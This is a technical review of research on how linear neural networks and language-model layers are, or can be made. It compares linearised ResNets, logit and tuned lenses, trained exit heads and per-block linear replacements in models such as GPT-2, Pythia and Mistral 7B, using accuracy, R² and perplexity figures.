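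The average path length counts the nonlinearity that remains available to the network, which may not use all of it. A channel with a slope of 0.9 counts as fully active although it is nearly linear, and so does an ordinary ReLU whose inputs are always positive. The measure also leaves out the size of the weights along a path.

The depth curve depends on where the active channels are. In the ResNet-56 without skip connections, they formed a connected block in the middle, and many other layers became completely linear. A linear map can then exactly replace everything after the block. With skip connections, the active channels were spread fairly evenly over the depth, so any cut that removed much of the network would also remove nonlinearity.

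### Removing nonlinearity early or late

To test the effect of timing, Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff switched on the penalty at different epochs while training a ResNet-56 with skip connections. They turned it off once about 80% of the channels were inactive, so all the networks ended with the same amount of nonlinearity. Networks linearised later were more accurate. Most of the difference arose within the first 15 epochs, and it was larger on harder datasets. In a small transformer trained to translate German into English, they removed every ReLU, leaving only attention and normalisation nonlinear. Removing the ReLUs later again gave better results, with the largest difference in the first 20 epochs.

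The nonlinearity can be removed as early as the start of training. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff did this by retraining linearised networks from random weights. Their full results include CIFAR-10 and versions with the linear channels shuffled. The retrained accuracies are averages over five runs.

| Network | Original | Linearised after training | Retrained, same channels | Retrained, shuffled within layers | Retrained, shuffled across network |
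|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| ResNet-56 | 92.7% | 89.2% | 89.0% | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-56, no skips | 84.8% | 81.3% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 74.0% |
| PyramidNet-110 | 94.7% | 91.5% | 91.4% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| ResNet-56 | 69.9% | 68.3% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 65.2% |
| ResNet-56, no skips | 56.7% | 54.8% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 47.0% |

On CIFAR-10, networks retrained with channels made linear early in training came within half a percentage point of the accuracy of networks that had the same channels linearised after training. The only large gap came from shuffling channels across all layers of the network without skip connections, which broke up its block of active layers.

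On CIFAR-100, every retrained network did worse than the one linearised after training. The gap was 1.5 to 3.1 points with skip connections and 7.8 to 9.5 without. In the network without skips, keeping the exact pattern of linear channels was no better than shuffling it, so the retrained networks weren't failing for lack of the right pattern. The linearised network's advantage must come mainly from the weights it had already learned. (It also had 30 more epochs of training, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of nine points.)

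Nonlinearity can therefore be necessary during training but not afterwards. For the network without skips on CIFAR-100, removing most of the nonlinearity after training lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, while leaving it out from the start lowered accuracy by 11.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding drops were 3.5 and 3.0 points, so there was no sign that training required the extra nonlinearity. A small accuracy drop in a finished network suggests that it could be simplified, but doesn't show that a simpler network would have learned the task.

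Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff conclude that much of a trained network's expressive power is unused. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the linearised networks kept training, with the learning rate reset to its original high value of 0.1, and may have learned to do without nonlinearity they had been using. The experiment does show that training can reach an accurate, mostly linear network more easily from trained weights than from random ones.

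Early removal can do the most harm even if networks are nearly linear early in training, because the removal is permanent. A network linearised at epoch 5 still lacks that nonlinearity at epoch 20, when it might have started to use it. Comparing removal at the two epochs shows only that having the nonlinearity available between them was useful. Early removal also means that the penalty selects which channels to linearise before the network has learned much, though the shuffling results suggest that this selection matters less.

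The benefit is also surprising because nonlinearity makes optimisation harder in other respects. Mehmeti-Göpel found that deep stacks of nonlinear layers make the loss surface rougher at the start of training, which tends to slow or destabilise learning. On CIFAR-100, the mostly linear network still ended up worse, though one might expect it to train more easily. The reason the extra nonlinearity helps remains unexplained.

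### Later evidence

Later work supports the idea that the early part of training is special. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) tracked which ReLUs are on or off for each input and found that these patterns tend to settle before the weights do. Once the pattern for an input has settled, further training adjusts the weights of a map that is linear near that input. The network as a whole can still be nonlinear, because different inputs can have different patterns. In transformers, the result covers only the ReLUs in the feed-forward layers.

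The method used to remove nonlinearity also affects how much of it a trained network seems to need. *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think* (Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand, 2025) compared linearising individual channels with linearising whole layers, starting from RepVGG-A2, an image classifier with no skip connections across its nonlinear layers and an ImageNet accuracy of 76.4%. Below an average path length of about 12, the networks linearised channel by channel were more accurate, and the accuracy gap widened as the paths got shorter. When the starting network was a ResNet on CIFAR-100, most of the gap disappeared, except in the shallowest networks.

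Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand attribute the gap to the mixture of short and long paths that partly linear layers allow. Removing whole layers can therefore overstate the depth a plain network needs after training. On CIFAR-100, removing nonlinearity channel by channel raised accuracy slightly at an average path length of around 3. They note that their method may not find the best network of each shape, and that networks trained from scratch might behave differently.

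There is less evidence about when to remove nonlinearity from large language models, although their blocks also become less linear during pretraining. Balogh linearised 12 feed-forward parts of an already trained model, using only 800 training steps on about 20,000 tokens, so the experiment tests only late removal. Mehmeti-Göpel suggests that large language models may need their full size only very early in training, and argues for shrinking them after a small fraction of the run. The direct evidence for this is from image classifiers and one small translation model. Testing it on a language model would require linearising the same parts at several points in pretraining and giving every version the same total training.

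## Replacing the later layers of a language model

Researchers who replace the later blocks of a language model with a linear map usually apply the map to each token's vector separately. This removes the blocks' attention, which moves information between tokens, as well as their nonlinearity. A drop in performance can therefore come from either loss or both.

### Lost attention

Let $h_{k,t}$ be the vector at position $t$ after block $k$. In a model that predicts the next token, attention gives each position access to itself and all earlier positions. The suffix therefore depends on many vectors, while the linear map receives only one:

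$$y_t = S_k(h_{k,1}, \dots, h_{k,t}), \qquad \hat y_t = A_kh_{k,t} + c_k$$

The vector $h_{k,t}$ already contains whatever the first $k$ blocks brought in from earlier words. After the cut, nothing more can arrive.

For example, suppose each position holds two random signs, $a_t$ and $b_t$, all independent. One possible suffix multiplies the two signs at the same position, which is nonlinear. Another copies $a$ from the previous position, which attention with fixed weights can do linearly. The table gives the best R² each kind of replacement can reach.

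| Replacement | Suffix computes $a_tb_t$ | Suffix computes $a_{t-1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map on position $t$ | 0 | 0 |
| Any function of position $t$ | 1 | 0 |
| Linear map on positions $t-1$ and $t$ | 0 | 1 |

The top row shows the usual measurement, which can't distinguish the two suffixes. Extending the linear map to every position is rarely practical, since 2,048 tokens of width 4,096 would require 8.4 million weights per output. Even that map would fail when the relevant position varies between texts, because its matrix is fixed and can't adjust to each text as a real model's attention weights do.

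It is possible to separate the two losses on paper. Let $m(h)$ be the average output over all contexts that produce the same vector $h$ at this position. The squared error of the linear map then splits exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert y-m(h)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert m(h)-\hat y\rVert^2$$

The term with $y-m(h)$ is the error that no function of this one vector could avoid, so it measures the effect of losing attention. The term with $m(h)-\hat y$ measures nonlinearity. There is no cross term because $y-m(h)$ averages to zero for every value of $h$. Yan, Ding and colleagues point out in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) that the least-squares map is the closest linear approximation to $m$.

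A researcher could estimate the split by training a large nonlinear network on the same single-position vectors. The network's error approximates the attention term, and the linear map's additional error approximates the nonlinear term. A poorly trained network would overstate the attention term. The split also has a conceptual weakness. A vector with thousands of entries may identify its whole context almost uniquely, so some function of it could predict the output perfectly, even if no realistic network would learn that function.

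### Fitting a matrix to the last block

For each cut depth, the least-squares map of Yom Din and colleagues is the matrix that minimises

$$\sum_s \lVert A_kh_k^{(s)} - h_L^{(s)}\rVert^2,$$

where $h_k^{(s)}$ and $h_L^{(s)}$ are the vectors recorded from sentence $s$ after block $k$ and after the last block. The map has no constant term.

On 3,000 new sentences, maps applied at the early layers of a 48-layer GPT-2 predicted the model's top token in 28% to 45% of cases. The map's top token was among the model's ten most likely tokens in 62% to 82% of cases. The logit lens, which reads the intermediate vector directly without a fitted map, matched the model's top token over 20 percentage points less often than the maps did at most depths before layer 44.

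The early figures look high partly because agreement is already well above zero before the first block. At that depth, GPT-2's vector encodes only the current token and its position, but a linear map can still learn that "States" often follows "United". Its agreement therefore reflects word-pair statistics rather than near-linearity in the later layers. A depth curve for a language model should include this baseline.

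The maps can replace only a few blocks under a stricter standard. Yom Din and colleagues let a 24-layer GPT-2 stop at a different depth for each token, depending on the gap in probability between the two most likely next tokens. At 95% agreement with the full model, the linear maps replaced an average of 3.3 blocks, and direct reading replaced 1.4. GPT-2 evidently lacks a long plateau like VGG-19's. The curves of GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers nearly coincided when plotted against relative depth. The deeper models therefore spread the same gradual improvement over more blocks, as ResNets do, instead of adding a plateau at the end.

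These results probably understate what a linear map can do. Each sentence supplied only one vector, so the 48-layer model, which has a width of 1,600, had 5.6 examples per dimension. By the Gaussian formula for least squares, estimation error adds about 22% to the variance that the best linear map leaves unexplained. The maps also depend somewhat on the kind of text. Using maps fitted to Wikipedia on news, or the reverse, reduced GPT-2's agreement by a relative 5.5% or 8%, depending on the direction.

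Yom Din and colleagues replaced one type of component at a time with linear maps in every block after the cut, to find out which components matter. Replacing attention leaves the feed-forward parts nonlinear but stops tokens from exchanging information after the cut, because the linear map acts on each position separately. Replacing the feed-forward parts keeps attention, and so the exchange between tokens. In the 24-layer GPT-2, from about layer 7 onwards, both replacements did less harm than replacing everything after the cut, and replacing attention did the least.

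This suggests that lost attention is the smaller part of the problem in GPT-2. But Yom Din and colleagues note that errors from linear feed-forward parts can disrupt the attention that follows, so some of the loss from those parts may also be an attention loss. Also, the test used only single sentences, which contain little distant information to retrieve. Late attention could matter much more in a long document, or for a rare token such as a name that last appeared several pages earlier.

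### Direct reading and the tuned lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. The table compares it with the two kinds of fitted map. Here $W_U$ is the model's output matrix and norm is its final normalisation.

| Method | Predicted distribution | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_k))$ | None |
| Yom Din and colleagues | $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_kh_k))$ | Last block's vector, by squared error |
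| Tuned lens | $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_kh_k+c_k))$ | Model's final distribution, by KL divergence |

Belrose and colleagues showed that direct reading with the logit lens can fail badly. They averaged the lens's predictions over a large sample of text and compared the resulting token frequencies with those from the model's real output, using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, whereas Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token.

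Training the tuned lens starts from the identity matrix and takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens. Belrose and colleagues tested it on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found much lower perplexity than with the logit lens. The tuned lens's perplexity fell fairly smoothly with depth. A map trained for one layer usually performed only modestly worse on nearby layers. The drop in performance was larger when the covariances of the two layers' activations were less alike (rank correlation −0.78), so the coordinates seem to change gradually from layer to layer.

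They also replaced the components of one token's vector along the most influential directions with values from a different text, then compared how the lens's output and the model's output changed. The changes were more similar at later layers, as one would expect if the lens imitates a short suffix better than a long one.

A high divergence can come from a badly fitted map as well as from nonlinearity in the later blocks. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares two 32-layer models, GPT-Neo-2.7B, which uses the same matrix for its input and output tokens, and Pythia-2.8B, which has separate ones. At the input, the tuned lens's divergence was about 17 bits for GPT-Neo and 7 bits for Pythia. Giving all of GPT-Neo's roughly 50,000 tokens equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 15.6 bits, so its map apparently did worse than a uniform guess.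 This suggests the map was badly fitted, so the 10-bit gap can't be taken as a difference in nonlinearity. Among newer models, Qwen3-4B (shared matrix) also had a higher divergence in its early layers than Qwen3-8B (separate matrices).

### Trained exit heads on Mistral 7B

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) replaced the output layer as well as the later blocks of the 32-block Mistral 7B. At three depths, Salfati attached an "exit head" made of a normalisation and a linear layer. Salfati initialised each head as a copy of the model's final head and trained it for 500 steps to predict the next token.

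This normalisation divides the whole vector by its size and then multiplies each entry by a fixed weight. Dividing every score by the same positive number does not change which token scores highest. For top-token agreement, the exit head is therefore equivalent to a single linear map in place of the whole suffix.

| Head attached at | Agreement with copied head | Agreement with trained head | Compute saved |
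|---|---|---|---|
| Block 15 | 5.5% | 30.2% | 53% |
| Block 23 | 19.6% | 40.4% | 28% |
| Block 27 | 33.7% | 49.4% | 16% |

The kept blocks were the same for both heads, so the vectors at block 15 must already have contained information about the next token in a form that the model's own head couldn't use. The later blocks thus do some work that a matrix could do, by converting this information into the form that the final head needs. Training helps less near the output (15.7 points at block 27, against 24.7 at block 15), which fits this explanation because the vectors there are closer to their final form.

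However, some of the gain may come not from decoding but from the heads learning which words are common in the Wikipedia articles, since Salfati trained and tested them on the same collection. Training a head the same way on the vectors before the first block would show how much of the 30.2% requires no computation by the model.

Even the best trained head disagreed with the model on half of all tokens, although it saved only 16% of the compute. The late blocks may compute something important that a linear map can't, but the small training set is another likely reason. Salfati trained each head's roughly 131 million weights on 8,192 tokens, or two per input dimension. At least three quarters of the vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens never appeared as a correct answer. Starting from the model's own head partly made up for this, but a linear head trained on more data might do considerably better.

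Salfati found that longer training at block 15 left agreement at about 30%. A later run used 10,000 steps and 866,000 tokens on three models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and TinyLlama) and reached 35% to 53%. Salfati concludes that the 30% ceiling came from a lack of data. But the later run also fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights, using an objective that rewarded accurate predictions at the early exits. The kept blocks could therefore adapt to the new heads, so the result doesn't measure how linear the original suffixes were. Training only the heads on the same 866,000 tokens would separate the effect of the data from the effect of changing the model.

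Agreement is also a poor measure of how serious the errors are. Salfati let Mistral stop early only when an exit head gave its top token a probability above 95%. This saved 6.4% of the compute, but perplexity rose from 11.32 to 15.63 because the heads often assigned high probabilities to wrong tokens.

### One map for all inputs or one for each context

Each map so far is global, meaning it uses the same matrix for every input. A linear approximation can also be local, holding only near one input. The function $h^2$ has a slope of 6 at $h=3$, so the tangent line there predicts 9.6 at $h=3.1$, where the true value is 9.61. At $h=-3$ the slope is −6. If $h$ is distributed symmetrically around zero, the best single line is flat and has an R² of 0, even though a line closely fits the function near any one point.

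Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tested the local kind of linearity. For one prompt at a time, they fixed the vectors of all tokens except the last and made a linear approximation of how each block responds to small changes in the last token's vector. They reduced this approximation to 32 dimensions. They then added a small vector for a concept, such as toxicity, before each block in turn and compared the resulting change in a score for that concept with the change they predicted from the approximation.

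Averaged over tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects across layers was 0.77 in GPT-2, 0.81 in GPT-2-medium and 0.995 in GPT-2-large. The approximation also identified how to spread a change over several layers, often with a fifth to a half of the effort of spreading it equally. These results are useful for steering a model, but they don't show that one matrix could replace the later blocks, because each prompt has its own approximation. It also predicts responses to small changes, not the output itself. The trend with size covers only three models from one family and doesn't imply that the later blocks of larger models are more linear globally.

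Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, uses the most local version of this approach, a separate linear map for each input. Golden runs the model, then freezes the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisations and the nonlinear factors in the activation functions at their values for that input. The frozen model is linear and reproduces the output vector with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ for models including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

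The map is accurate only at that exact input. For example, the sigmoid is 0.88 at $x=2$, so freezing it there replaces the activation function $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ with the line $0.88x$. The line matches the function at 2, but the function's slope there is 1.09, so the line is wrong for nearby inputs. At $x=-2$ the line gives −1.76, while the function gives −0.24. An exact match on a single input isn't evidence of linearity, since for any nonzero vector $h$ and any output $y$, the matrix $yh^\top/\lVert h\rVert^2$ sends $h$ to $y$.

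The Jacobian lens builds a global map out of local ones. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change in one intermediate vector affects the last block's vectors at the same and all later positions. These effects form a matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian. They averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

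$$J_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{k,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The lens then replaces all the later blocks with $J_k$ and keeps the model's output layer. The average includes effects that attention carries forward to later tokens, but this doesn't restore the information the position would have received from earlier tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues designed the lens to find concepts that a model could put into words, such as the intermediate steps of a calculation. They criticise the tuned lens because it tends to "skip ahead" to the final answer. Skipping ahead is the right behaviour when measuring whether a linear map can replace the suffix, because the aim is to reproduce the output.

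An average of local slopes is not generally the best global map. Yan and colleagues show that the two are equal if the activations are Gaussian, under mild conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}[J] = C_{yh}C_{hh}^{-1}$$

For the function $h^3$ with $h$ standard normal, the average slope and the least-squares slope are both 3. If $h$ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, the average slope is 7.5 and the least-squares slope is 3.4. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the gap between the two maps shrank towards the output, and so did the best linear map's error. Their target was the last block's vector averaged over the current and later positions, so this error isn't the same as the loss in next-token prediction.

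Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real activations are far from Gaussian because a few entries are enormous. They also show in four open models that the averaged matrix can differ greatly from the matrices for individual contexts. A LessWrong post, *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, reports a case where averaging worked very poorly. Leaving the first 32 positions out of the fit improved the median rank of the target token in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, but direct reading still ranked it about 100 times better. Least squares is safer for measuring a suffix, because no other linear map has a lower average squared error.

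Another option is to use several maps, each covering many contexts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) divides the activations at each layer into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately in each. Least-squares maps could be fitted to each cluster in the same way. If eight maps reproduced the output much better than one, the suffix would be closer to linear within each cluster than over all inputs together. But choosing the cluster is a nonlinear step, so success with eight maps wouldn't show that a single matrix could replace the later blocks.

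## Linearising language model blocks one at a time

Replacing all the later blocks with a single linear map doesn't show which of them need their nonlinearity. To find out, researchers linearise one block, or one part of a block, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Published scores vary widely, from 0.22 to 0.996 for GPT-2 alone, because the papers replace different parts of a block and define the score differently. Even when replacing any one block does little harm, replacing several together can ruin the model.

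### Why blocks can look almost perfectly linear

In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) fitted the best linear map from the vectors entering each block to the vectors leaving it. Their linearity score is the R² of this fit. The score was close to 1 in every model they tested, from families including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM, and their headline figure was 0.99. When they subtracted each block's input from its output, leaving only the block's own update, the scores fell considerably.

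The skip connection can produce this pattern by itself. Write the block's output as $y = x + u$, where $x$ is the input and $u$ is the update. Suppose that no linear map can predict anything about $u$ from $x$, and that the variance of $u$ is a fraction $r$ of the variance of $x$. Then $u$ is uncorrelated with $x$, so the variances add. The best linear map just copies $x$, and its error is the whole of $u$:

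$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(u)} = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

If the update has 1% of the input's variance, the score is 1/1.01, or 0.99, however nonlinear the update is. At 10%, the score is still 0.91. Without the skip connection, the same update scores 0. Razzhigaev and colleagues give part of this explanation, having found that block updates are small compared with the vectors they are added to.

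The best linear map for $y$ is the identity plus the best linear map for $u$, so fitting either one gives the same replacement, with the same error and the same effect on the model. The two scores differ only in the variance in the denominator.

A score of 0.99 leaves only 1% of the output's variance unexplained, but 1% can matter a great deal. Salfati projected GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto the 64 of 768 directions with the most variance. This kept about 99% of the variance, yet perplexity rose from 47 to 524.

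Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that the average score fell gradually during pretraining in all the models they examined. But this score included the skip connection, so it could have fallen because the updates grew, even if they became no more nonlinear. For example, if completely unpredictable updates grew from 1% to 5% of the input's variance, the score would fall from 0.990 to 0.952.

Fine-tuning raised the score without the skip connection in all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, by between 0.004 and 0.382. The decrease during pretraining was in a different score, so the two trends don't show that fine-tuning reverses what pretraining did. A narrow task may simply produce less varied activations, which are easier for a linear map to fit, as with collapsed classes in an image classifier.

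In another experiment, Razzhigaev and colleagues pretrained small models with a penalty that pulled the vectors of neighbouring layers towards the same direction. The penalty made the blocks less linear, measured without the skip connection. It also raised a 650-million-parameter model's average score on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, from 43.3 to 46.1. The researchers suggest that the model made up for the smaller differences between layers with stronger nonlinear processing. If so, a small update is not evidence that the block computes it linearly.

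### Feed-forward parts

The feed-forward part gives the cleanest measurement of nonlinearity because it processes each position separately. A linear map applied at the same position gets the same input, so a poor fit can't be due to missing context.

Whipp fitted maps to all 12 feed-forward parts of three small models and scored them on held-out text, without the skip connection. (Whipp, Balogh and Salfati all number blocks from 0, and the block numbers here follow them.)

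| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The three models share no trend in linearity over depth. GPT-2 is least linear in blocks 5 to 9, while Pythia-160M becomes steadily more linear across those blocks. The two models have the same width, depth and activation function, so neither size nor activation function determines the pattern. Whipp concludes that linearity is learned rather than architectural, but this goes a little too far because, as Balogh points out, the architectures differ in another way. GPT-2 runs attention and then the feed-forward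 part, while Pythia runs both in parallel on the same input. Balogh thinks this leaves Pythia's feed-forward parts with more nonlinear computation to do.

The overall pattern is fairly stable. When Whipp refitted the maps on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.95 to 0.99 in each model. Individual scores are less reliable, so small differences between neighbouring blocks mean little. For example, GPT-2's block 10 has an R² of 0.67 in the table, 0.74 in a run with more tokens, and an average of 0.43 over five held-out stretches of text.

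A block can also have a high score when most of what it computes is not linear. The map for GPT-2's block 2 gets at least 90% of its score from a single output direction, and its R² for the median output feature is only 0.16. Pythia-160M's block 0 is linear in most of what it computes, although its map has a lower overall score of 0.92. That map needs 376 directions to reach 90% of its score, and its R² for the median feature is 0.89.

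Whipp tried to identify what the maps miss by adding a few products of pairs of linear features. This raised R² by less than 0.01 for most blocks and never by more than 0.13, so the missing computation is not a simple product of two features.

Balogh measured what the missing part costs, by replacing one feed-forward part at a time and recording the rise in perplexity.

| Model | Cheapest block | Rise | Most expensive block | Rise |
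|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 8 | 1.6% | 23 | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 5 | 0.4% | 31 | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 8.6% | 2 | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 12 | 3.1% | 6 | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | 7.4% | 2 | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 10 | 1.9% | 0 | 513.2% |

(For the three smaller Pythia models, Balogh tested only five or six blocks each.)

In GPT-2 Medium, linearising any one of blocks 2 to 15 raises perplexity by between 1.6% and 2.5%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase is less than 4% for each of blocks 7 to 15, but linearising block 0 makes perplexity about six times as high. The small sample used for the fits probably inflates that figure, though the middle blocks had the same limitation and their increases were still small. In Pythia-1B, linearising block 0 raises perplexity by only 27%, so Balogh describes a sharp threshold between the two models. Only one model is above the supposed threshold,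 so the large increase could equally be a peculiarity of Pythia-2.8B.

Whipp and Balogh both tested Pythia-160M, and their combined results are another case where R² poorly predicts how much replacing a block hurts performance. Of the five blocks that Balogh replaced, block 5 had the smallest effect on performance, with an R² of 0.74. Replacing block 0, which has an R² of 0.92, hurt performance twice as much as replacing block 5, and replacing block 11 also hurt it more, despite an R² of 0.99.

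The increase in perplexity also differs between the papers. Linearising block 2 adds about 53 points in Balogh's paper and 56 in Whipp's, while linearising block 0 adds about 8 and about 52. Both used Wikipedia text, and it isn't clear why the details of sampling and fitting would matter so much more for block 0 than for block 2.

A small average increase in loss can also hide large increases on a few tokens. Balogh compared GPT-2 Medium's loss on each token before and after making block 12 linear. The median increase was 0.003, but for one token in twenty it was at least 0.45. Knowing the word barely helped predict which tokens these would be. For the words with the largest increases on one set of Wikipedia articles, those increases had a correlation of only 0.04 with the increases for the same words on other articles.

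Within a single layer, larger approximation errors tend to change the model's predictions more. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, fitted a separate map to each small neighbourhood of similar vectors, then ran the remaining layers on the approximated output. The average rank correlation between the size of the error and the change in predictions was 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT-2. Sensitivity to errors also varies with depth, so this result is consistent with the mismatch between R² and perplexity across blocks.

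### Whole blocks

Salfati fitted linear maps to whole blocks, attention included, again without the skip connection. In Mistral 7B, R² rose with depth.

| Block | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.93 |

Salfati concludes that early blocks construct nonlinear features and late blocks refine them almost linearly. But each map receives only one position at a time, so a low score can also reflect missing information that attention would have brought from other positions. The same is true when a map replaces the whole suffix. The problem is worst at block 0, where Mistral's input vector depends only on the current token. The inputs to later blocks already contain much of their context, which could raise the score even if all the blocks were equally nonlinear. Fitting the feed-forward parts separately would show how much of the rise remains without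 attention. The individual values are rough, since Salfati fitted the maps with only two tokens per dimension.

For GPT-2, Salfati reports an R² of about 0.95 at every depth, while Whipp's scores for the feed-forward parts of the same model go as low as 0.22. Salfati's maps also cover attention, but this is unlikely to explain the higher scores, since it gives each map more to predict from the same input. The difference probably has more to do with Salfati's formula, which divides the error by the mean square of the update without first subtracting the update's average. If an update has an average of 3 and a variance of 1, its mean square is 10, and always predicting 3 leaves an error of 1. That prediction scores 0.9 by Salfati's formula and 0 by the usual one. Salfati's maps have no constant term, but a map can use any large, nearly constant activation in place of one.

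The four sets of results therefore answer different questions.

| Source | Part replaced | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | Whole block | R² with the skip connection | Close to 0.99 |
| Whipp | Feed-forward part | R² of the update | 0.22 to 0.996 |
| Balogh | Feed-forward part | Rise in perplexity | 0.4% to 513% |
| Salfati | Whole block | R² of the update, average not subtracted | 0.17 to about 0.95 |

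Of these, only Balogh's score directly measures whether the model can do without a part's nonlinearity. Whipp's R² is the best measure of how nonlinear the part itself is.

### Why the costs do not add up

Salfati replaced block 31 of Mistral 7B, which has 218 million parameters, with a linear map that has 6.3 million, and perplexity rose by 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151.

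Part of the gap arises because equal increases in loss multiply perplexity. From Salfati's baseline of 11.32, five increases in loss as large as the one from block 31 would add about 12 points of perplexity. The other 139 points could come from interactions between the replacements, but replacing the other blocks may also have raised the loss more than replacing block 31 did, even one at a time. Salfati doesn't give the increase for each block, or say which five blocks were replaced and in which model.

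Balogh's figures for GPT-2 Medium are better evidence of interaction. Each of blocks 4 to 15 costs at most 2.5% alone. If these costs simply compounded, linearising all 12 would raise perplexity by at most 34%. When Balogh replaced them all at once, it rose by 246%. (The two measurements used different stretches of text, but that is unlikely to account for a sevenfold difference.)

Salfati describes two mechanisms. The first is that errors accumulate. If $\epsilon_n$ is the error of the map that replaces block $n$, the altered vectors follow

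$$\hat x_{n+1} = \hat x_n + f_n(\hat x_n) + \epsilon_n,$$

where $f_n$ is the original block's update. The skip connection carries every earlier error forward in $\hat x_n$, and each replacement adds a new one. *Replacement Learning* (2026) gives a general bound for networks with several replaced blocks. In simplified notation it is

$$\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert \le \sum_r \Pi_r\,\delta_r.$$

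Here $\delta_r$ limits the new error at replaced block $r$, and $\Pi_r$ is the most that the layers after it can magnify that error. The proof swaps in the replacements one at a time and adds up the changes. The total grows at most in proportion to the number of replacements if the later layers don't magnify errors, but it can grow much faster if they do. For example, with five consecutive replacements at the end of a network, each adding an error of size 1, a magnification of 1.5 per block raises the bound from 5 to about 13.

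Each replacement also changes the inputs to later blocks. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron outputs its input unchanged, so a linear map can match the neuron exactly. If an earlier replacement lowers the input by 2, the input lies between −1 and 1. The ReLU would set the negative values to zero, but the map still passes them on. Refitting the map helps a little, but no linear map can match the ReLU on the new range. In Salfati's five-block test, R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 as the replacements went on.

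The order of replacement determines which inputs change. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* replaced feed-forward parts from the last layer backwards, so each part still had its original input when it was replaced. But each replacement changes the inputs to the maps already in place in later layers. Working forwards instead allows each new map to be fitted to the inputs it will receive.

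Even without replacement errors, a stack of nearly linear blocks can also be far from linear, so high scores for single blocks don't show that one matrix can replace the suffix. Suppose each of 32 blocks adds an update with 1% of its input's variance, and no linear map can predict any part of these updates from the earlier vectors. Each block then scores 0.99 with its skip connection included, but the best linear map across all 32 blocks scores only $1/1.01^{32}$, or about 0.73.

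### Replacing several parts and retraining the rest

Balogh's stepwise linearisation of GPT-2 Medium's feed-forward parts, with brief retraining after each replacement, gave these results.

| Parts linearised | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27.17 |
| 1 | 24.79 |
| 2 | 24.65 |
| 5 | 27.17 |
| 8 | 32.78 |
| 12 | 46.71 |

The early improvement looks like adaptation to Wikipedia text, because the baseline of 27.17 is the original model with no extra training. This weakens Balogh's description of the first five replacements as free. Replacing the 12 parts gradually didn't clearly help. It ended 72% above the baseline after 800 training steps, and replacing them all at once and then training for 300 steps gave the same result.

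Balogh then linearised only blocks 10 to 13, trained on far more text, and included the control that the stepwise experiment lacked.

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Four parts linear, no retraining | +17.9% |
| Four parts linear, 2,000 training steps | −10.2% |
| Four parts linear, further training | −13.5% |
| Original model, same training budget | −14.8% |
| Learned mixture of linear and original parts | −17.3% |

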